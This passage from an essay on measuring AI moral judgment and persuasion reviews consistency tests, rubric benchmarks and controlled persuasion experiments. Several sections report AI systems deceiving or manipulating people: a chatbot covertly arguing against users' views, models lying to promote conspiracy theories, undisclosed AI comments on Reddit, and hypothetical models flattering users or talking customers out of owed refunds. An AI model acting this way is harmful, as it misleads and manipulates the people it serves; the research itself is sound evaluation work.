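Changing details such as the weekday altered verdicts no more often than chance would. The result for moving the instructions is the most damaging, because moving them leaves every word of the quarrel unchanged. By the *f*/2 rule, at least 11% of those verdicts were wrong. The result for changing the voice is less clear, since the way people tell a story can be evidence about how they behaved.

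It can be hard to decide whether an added cue is relevant to a moral judgment. In one case, a man writes that caffeine often makes his girlfriend anxious, and that she was upset when he questioned her request for a cup of Earl Grey. He ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three blamed him instead. His later opinion can't change what he did, but it might suggest that he was more overbearing than he admits. Before counting this change as an inconsistency, a tester should ask people whether they think the sentence is relevant.

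Models that act can be even less stable. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored a leaking chemical plant and had to choose between intervening at once and obeying an instruction to wait for legal review. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran every combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. They also checked whether models switched back and forth as the stakes rose. A model might start intervening once the leak threatens a school, but it shouldn't go back to waiting when the leak gets worse. No model was coherent on all three jobs.

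Another check is whether moral judgments form a consistent ranking. Someone who thinks A is worse than B and B is worse than C should also think A is worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using violations of values such as loyalty, fairness and physical safety. They tested each model on 12 sets of comparisons. The choices in 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking at least loosely, but in only eight sets did they follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. The models answered without reasoning first, so they may do better in normal use.

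Averaging removed most of this disorder. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices across all 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking much like most people's, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of these models, the pooled ranking matched none of the sets it came from. An evaluator who reports only averages could credit a model with a moral outlook that guided none of its choices.

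### Changes that should matter

A model that calls every action wrong will pass any test that changes only morally irrelevant details, because its answer never changes. A roadmap for testing moral competence, which Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026, therefore calls for tests that change relevant details as well. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when it learns that the lie protects a surprise party, but not when only the day changes.

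An evaluator can report the share of irrelevant changes that did not change the verdict and the share of relevant changes that did. A model that always says "wrong" gets 100% and 0%, and one that answers by coin toss gets about 50% on both. The two figures should total about 100% for any test-taker who ignores the cases, because if the probability of saying "wrong" is *p* each time, two answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which sum to 1. Only the amount above 100% is evidence that the model is responding to the right details.

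The roadmap also recommends cases that can't be in models' training data, since the familiar dilemmas are already there, along with the commentary on them. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

A model may become more consistent without becoming better at judging. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged best. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The training also hardly affected another kind of inconsistency. When the two sides of a quarrel each told their story, the model agreed with both in 44% of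 cases, compared with 45% before. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to give matching forecasts for an event and its opposite. Large mismatches fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between its forecasts for paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Keeping some checks hidden from developers is therefore sensible.

### Grading the considerations

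Ethicists who disagree about a verdict may still agree about what a good answer must consider. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) similarly sees their role as helping people make more informed choices while leaving room for disagreement about how much each cost and benefit should weigh. This suggests asking a panel for a list of considerations instead of a verdict.

For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a seriously harmful feature to +3 for an essential one. A second specialist reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. A language model marks which criteria an answer meets.

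To check that the lists don't favour one side, specialists wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, too close to tell apart. So the scoring apparently allows for different verdicts, unlike a consensus key.

The written reasoning of the 14 models tested on the benchmark met, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they wrote more and so mentioned more of the listed points.

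Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores reflect the lists more than the models' reasoning. When they gave three leading models the specialists' own task of writing criteria, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the specialists' points. The same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68% to 72%. This is a fair correction, because leaving a point out of an answer doesn't prove that the model missed it. But it mostly concerns noticing considerations, and a long list can include nearly all of them without weighing any. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86%.

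Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After two models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were plainly too demanding, but both rewriting models were also among the 13 being graded. Their scores rose on average by about as much as the others' did, which suggests that they didn't favour themselves, but they may still have made the criteria too lenient for every model. The new criteria also barely separate the models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. Like the MSCEIT, the revised test may have become too easy to identify unusual skill.

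The specialists' arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55. If those scores are on the same scale as the models' scores, which the published formula leaves unclear, all 13 models outscored the specialists even before the rewriting. This doesn't show that the models reason better, because the specialists wrote only about 500 words each. The gap is probably there because specialists don't agree closely about what an answer must mention, and a longer answer has more chances to mention it.

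A list of considerations is still a consensus key for what matters. Slaveholders could have written a careful list of what to consider when deciding whether to sell a slave and left out the slave's family. A test-taker who raised the family's grief would then have earned no credit for it. Graders should therefore be able to credit a sound consideration that isn't on the list if specialists who don't know who raised it judge it relevant. This may come up often with strong models. Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points only in the models' lists as only in the specialists' lists, though many of the models' extra points were about framing and practical advice.

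Most dilemmas of this kind also state their moral features outright, which makes them easy to notice. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues graded five abilities separately: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising when information is missing. Six models generally did better than non-experts on standard cases, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers buried the important features among irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that irrelevant noise changed how many features eight models listed more than it changed what those features were about. But this result only shows stability, and a model can be stable while missing the same feature every time.

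### Comparing the spread of answers

The remaining method includes human disagreement in what a model should match. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 60% of people judge an action acceptable and the model does so in 90% of its runs, the gap is 0.30.

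This scoring penalizes respondents who always give the majority's verdict, though they do very well under mode scoring. Their gap is only 0.05 when people are split 95 to 5, but 0.45 when the split is 55 to 45. Russo and colleagues' models had a similar problem. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25, which rose to about 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas, where they often kept giving one verdict. Some of this gap is due to chance, because with about 32 judgments per dilemma, even a model that matched people's true split perfectly would show an average gap of about 0.10 on the most divided dilemmas.

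The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of those the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35% of theirs. Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by telling models which values to consider, drawn at random in proportion to how often people had raised them on similar topics. Changing the instructions can therefore improve the match without improving the model's judgment.

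Matching the spread is a reasonable goal for a model that has to represent public opinion, as in a simulated survey. As a test of moral judgment, it has the same weakness as the vote. If nine in ten free colonists accepted slavery, a model with a perfect score would have defended it nine times out of ten. The method also conflicts with the consistency checks, because a model that reproduces a 60 to 40 split gives different answers to the same question.

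An evaluator can avoid the conflict by asking separately for the model's verdict and for its estimate of how people would divide. Asking for both also suits someone who wants advice about a quarrel. They usually read only one reply, so a model that would take the other side in four runs out of ten doesn't show them how people would divide.

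## Measuring persuasion by what it changes

A test of persuasion can measure how a message changes readers' views, so it needs neither an answer key nor a panel. If a model argues for a higher minimum wage, and its readers end up supporting one more than similar people who never saw the argument, the model persuaded them, even if a panel would rate the argument as weak. Researchers can also ask people how persuasive a message is, so persuasion is one of the few social skills for which they can compare ratings of a performance with its actual effect.

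### How well ratings predict the effect

Health campaigns and advertisers often show several drafts to a sample of people, ask how convincing each one is, and run the one rated highest. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages with known ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which is not significantly better than chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 66%, so the ratings could be no better than chance or could pick the more effective message two times in three.

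Defenders of ratings reply that people who find a message persuasive tend to be the ones it changes. In 2007 James Dillard and colleagues put the average correlation between perceived and actual persuasiveness at 0.41. But that figure comes mostly from comparing people with each other, while choosing a message requires comparing messages. In this invented example, six people each see one of two anti-smoking advertisements, rate it from 1 to 10, and later report how much their wish to quit has grown.

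| | Ratings | Rise in wish to quit | Average rating | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny advertisement | 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Grim advertisement | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 |

Across the six people, ratings and effects correlate at 0.66. The funny advertisement still gets the higher average rating and does less good.

Later work is more favourable to ratings. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* summarises the dispute and cites a randomised trial, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. In that trial, the anti-vaping advertisements that people found more persuasive at the start left them less susceptible to vaping much later. So ratings can be informative, at least for anti-vaping advertisements.

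Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. These professionals did no better than members of the public. An answer key for persuasive writing may therefore be no better if experts make it than if laypeople do.

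### The standard experiment

Most recent experiments on AI persuasion measure the change directly, in roughly this way:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns them at random to talk with an AI model that argues for the statement, a person who argues for it, or a control partner who discusses something unrelated.
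3. After the conversation, they rate the same statement again.
4. The effect of each persuader is the average final rating in that group minus the average in the control group.

Suppose all three groups start at 40, and finish at 54 with the model, 49 with the person and 41 with the control partner. The model's effect is 13 points and the person's is 8, so the model leads by 5. Without the control group, both effects would include the one point that people drift when asked the same question twice. Random assignment is also needed, because the model might otherwise have talked to more open-minded people.

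The first rating isn't necessary, since randomly assigned groups start out about equal, but it saves a lot of money. If first and final ratings correlate at ρ, adjusting for the first leaves 1 − ρ² of the variance in the final rating. At a correlation of 0.8 that is 36%, so the experiment needs about a third as many people for the same precision.

### Debate champions and canvassers

The strongest test of this kind is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

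To find good opponents, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

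| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any moment in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be luck.

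The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, to which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. An unrestricted model also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The result supports the claim that these models persuade better by text, but not that they are better at judging what to say. That difference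 may not matter to somebody deciding whether to hire a canvasser or run a model, but it should matter to researchers studying social insight, who would learn more from the restricted version.

### Why the score has room above the best person

A persuasion experiment rewards any argument that changes participants' opinions, including one that would lose points under a consensus key because nobody on the panel would have chosen it. Participants only report their own opinions, so they don't have to recognise good technique or even notice it.

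This leaves room to measure a persuader who is better than everyone else in the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, counting the returning debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. But a debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and a random online worker about eight. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's result towards their group's average, which would hide an exceptional individual. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly ahead of the AI, but if all of them had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 should have been that far ahead by luck alone.

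### Eight weeks of argument and one conversation

A persuader who wins every conversation may still change few minds outside the experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation.

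| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A likely reason is that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. In the simplest case,

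average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

If the topic came up with one user in ten, and each of those users moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average would be 0.036, very close to the actual result. The same average could come from every user hearing a little about the topic and hardly moving. Timing may explain part of the gap too, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade.

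Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That seems right, and is consistent with the debaters' defeat. Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the amount of exposure to compare skill, while the eight-week experiment measured influence by letting exposure vary as it does in life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly concludes that current models beat professionals in the laboratory but probably not outside it. An evaluator who has measured only skill or only influence shouldn't use that result to estimate the other.

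Changing an opinion may not change behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two effects can be unrelated. They also cite its finding that fact-heavy conversations, which work best on opinions, are less effective at getting people to act politically. However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on an older body of 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, finds that the version that does better on attitudes generally also does better on intentions and behaviour. Both findings could be right, since a live conversation with a model differs from a reworded message in several ways. But if the aim is to learn what people do, it is safer to measure their behaviour directly. For example, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026),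 in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied commercial influence by looking at which book people chose to receive.

### What still limits the measure

Opinion scales stop at 100, so a stronger persuader's measured lead can shrink when people already mostly agree. Suppose a strong persuader closes a fifth of the distance between someone's opinion and full agreement, and a weaker one closes a tenth. With people who start at 20, they gain 16 and 8 points, a lead of 8. With people who start at 80, they gain 4 and 2, a lead of only 2, although neither persuader has changed. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern and suggest that lack of room partly explains it. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the proposal (25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 among people fairly favourable to it (75th percentile). Recruiting people who start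 out opposed helps, as does reporting results separately by starting point. The donation test also has a ceiling, of £1.

Effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI (2025)*, an earlier project led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people from their policy experiments, most of them after about ten months.

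| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, but that lead matters much less than the original one. Participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and donations did not differ detectably between those who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to a canvasser.

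The choice of opponents also limits the claim. The canvassers normally work face to face, and here they had to type to strangers, without pasting in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators, politicians or a friend the listener already trusts might do better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. An advertisement can't answer an objection, so beating one is little evidence that a model could beat a canvasser, but it may be the relevant comparison for a campaign deciding how to spend its budget.

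Requiring consent also makes experiments less realistic, because people who agree to take part will sit through a quarter of an hour of argument with a stranger, which most people scrolling through their phones won't. Studying people who haven't agreed would avoid that problem but create a worse one. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling anybody that a machine had written them. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and earned 137 "deltas", the symbol users award to a comment that has changed their view. The forum offered a natural setting and an existing measure of persuasion, but the users were furious and the researchers scrapped the study. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the persuasive tactics of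 the covert accounts.

### Persuading people of something false

An outcome measure can show that people changed their minds, but not whether their new views are closer to the truth. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often shifted opposing voters by 10 points or more, in either direction. If a model can persuade people towards either side of the same question, its success in persuading them can't be evidence that it is right.

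*The Levers of Political Persuasion* checked the factual claims that 19 models made while discussing 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The kinds of training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this work and a companion study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that inaccuracy was a particular problem when chatbots supported right-wing positions.

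False claims may persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims, accurate or not, explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. With so few groups, that gap is weak evidence by itself. The participants' ratings are stronger evidence, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

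Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. People whom the model argued towards a conspiracy rated it as more informative than people it argued away from one. Subsequent corrections could undo the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. An evaluator can report how persuasive a model is with and without that instruction, along with the share of its claims that are false.

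### Other skills, and an angry customer

Other social skills can be measured by their outcomes, as persuasion can, if they are meant to change another person or a situation and the tester can observe that change without asking anyone to rate the performance. Several skills meet these conditions, but a bad performance can also score well on each measure, just as lying can raise a persuasion score.

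| Skill | What to measure | How a bad performance could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting somebody | Their mood the next day | Flattering them |
| Explaining an idea | A test of the idea a week later | Drilling them on the test questions |
| Negotiating | The value of the deal | Inventing a rival offer |
| Settling a quarrel | Whether both sides keep the agreement for three months | Pressing the weaker side to give in |

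Tact is harder to measure this way, because its best result is often that nothing happens. Moral advice is harder still, because people who disagree about what somebody should do will also disagree about which results count as success.

Calming an angry customer is a good candidate. A company that wants to know whether a model does it better than its staff could adapt the persuasion experiment:

1. Customers who open a chat with a complaint learn that the company is comparing ways of handling complaints, and that they may be talking to a person or an AI. Those who decline get the normal service.
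2. Those who agree rate their anger from 0 to 100, and a computer assigns them at random to the model, an experienced complaints agent, or a polite fixed script that takes down the details. The script is the control, and it matters because people tend to write in when they are angriest and would cool down somewhat anyway.
3. All three can offer the same refunds and repairs. Otherwise the test will mostly measure who gives away more money.
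4. Customers rate their anger again at the end of the chat and the next day. The company also counts who complains again or cancels within a month, including customers who left before the second rating. If it counted only those who stayed, a model that drove the angriest people away would look soothing.

If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.6 with the first ones, about 250 customers per group give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Differences between agents would raise the number of customers needed. The human group should include at least 20 or 30 agents, since two or three could be unusually good or bad. A fourth group could talk to a model limited to the agents' reply length and speed, to show how much of any lead the model has comes from longer, faster replies.

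The company should also have somebody work out what each customer is owed, without knowing who handled the complaint, and compare it with what the customer got. A model that gently talked people out of refunds they were owed might score very well on measures of customer anger and repeat complaints.
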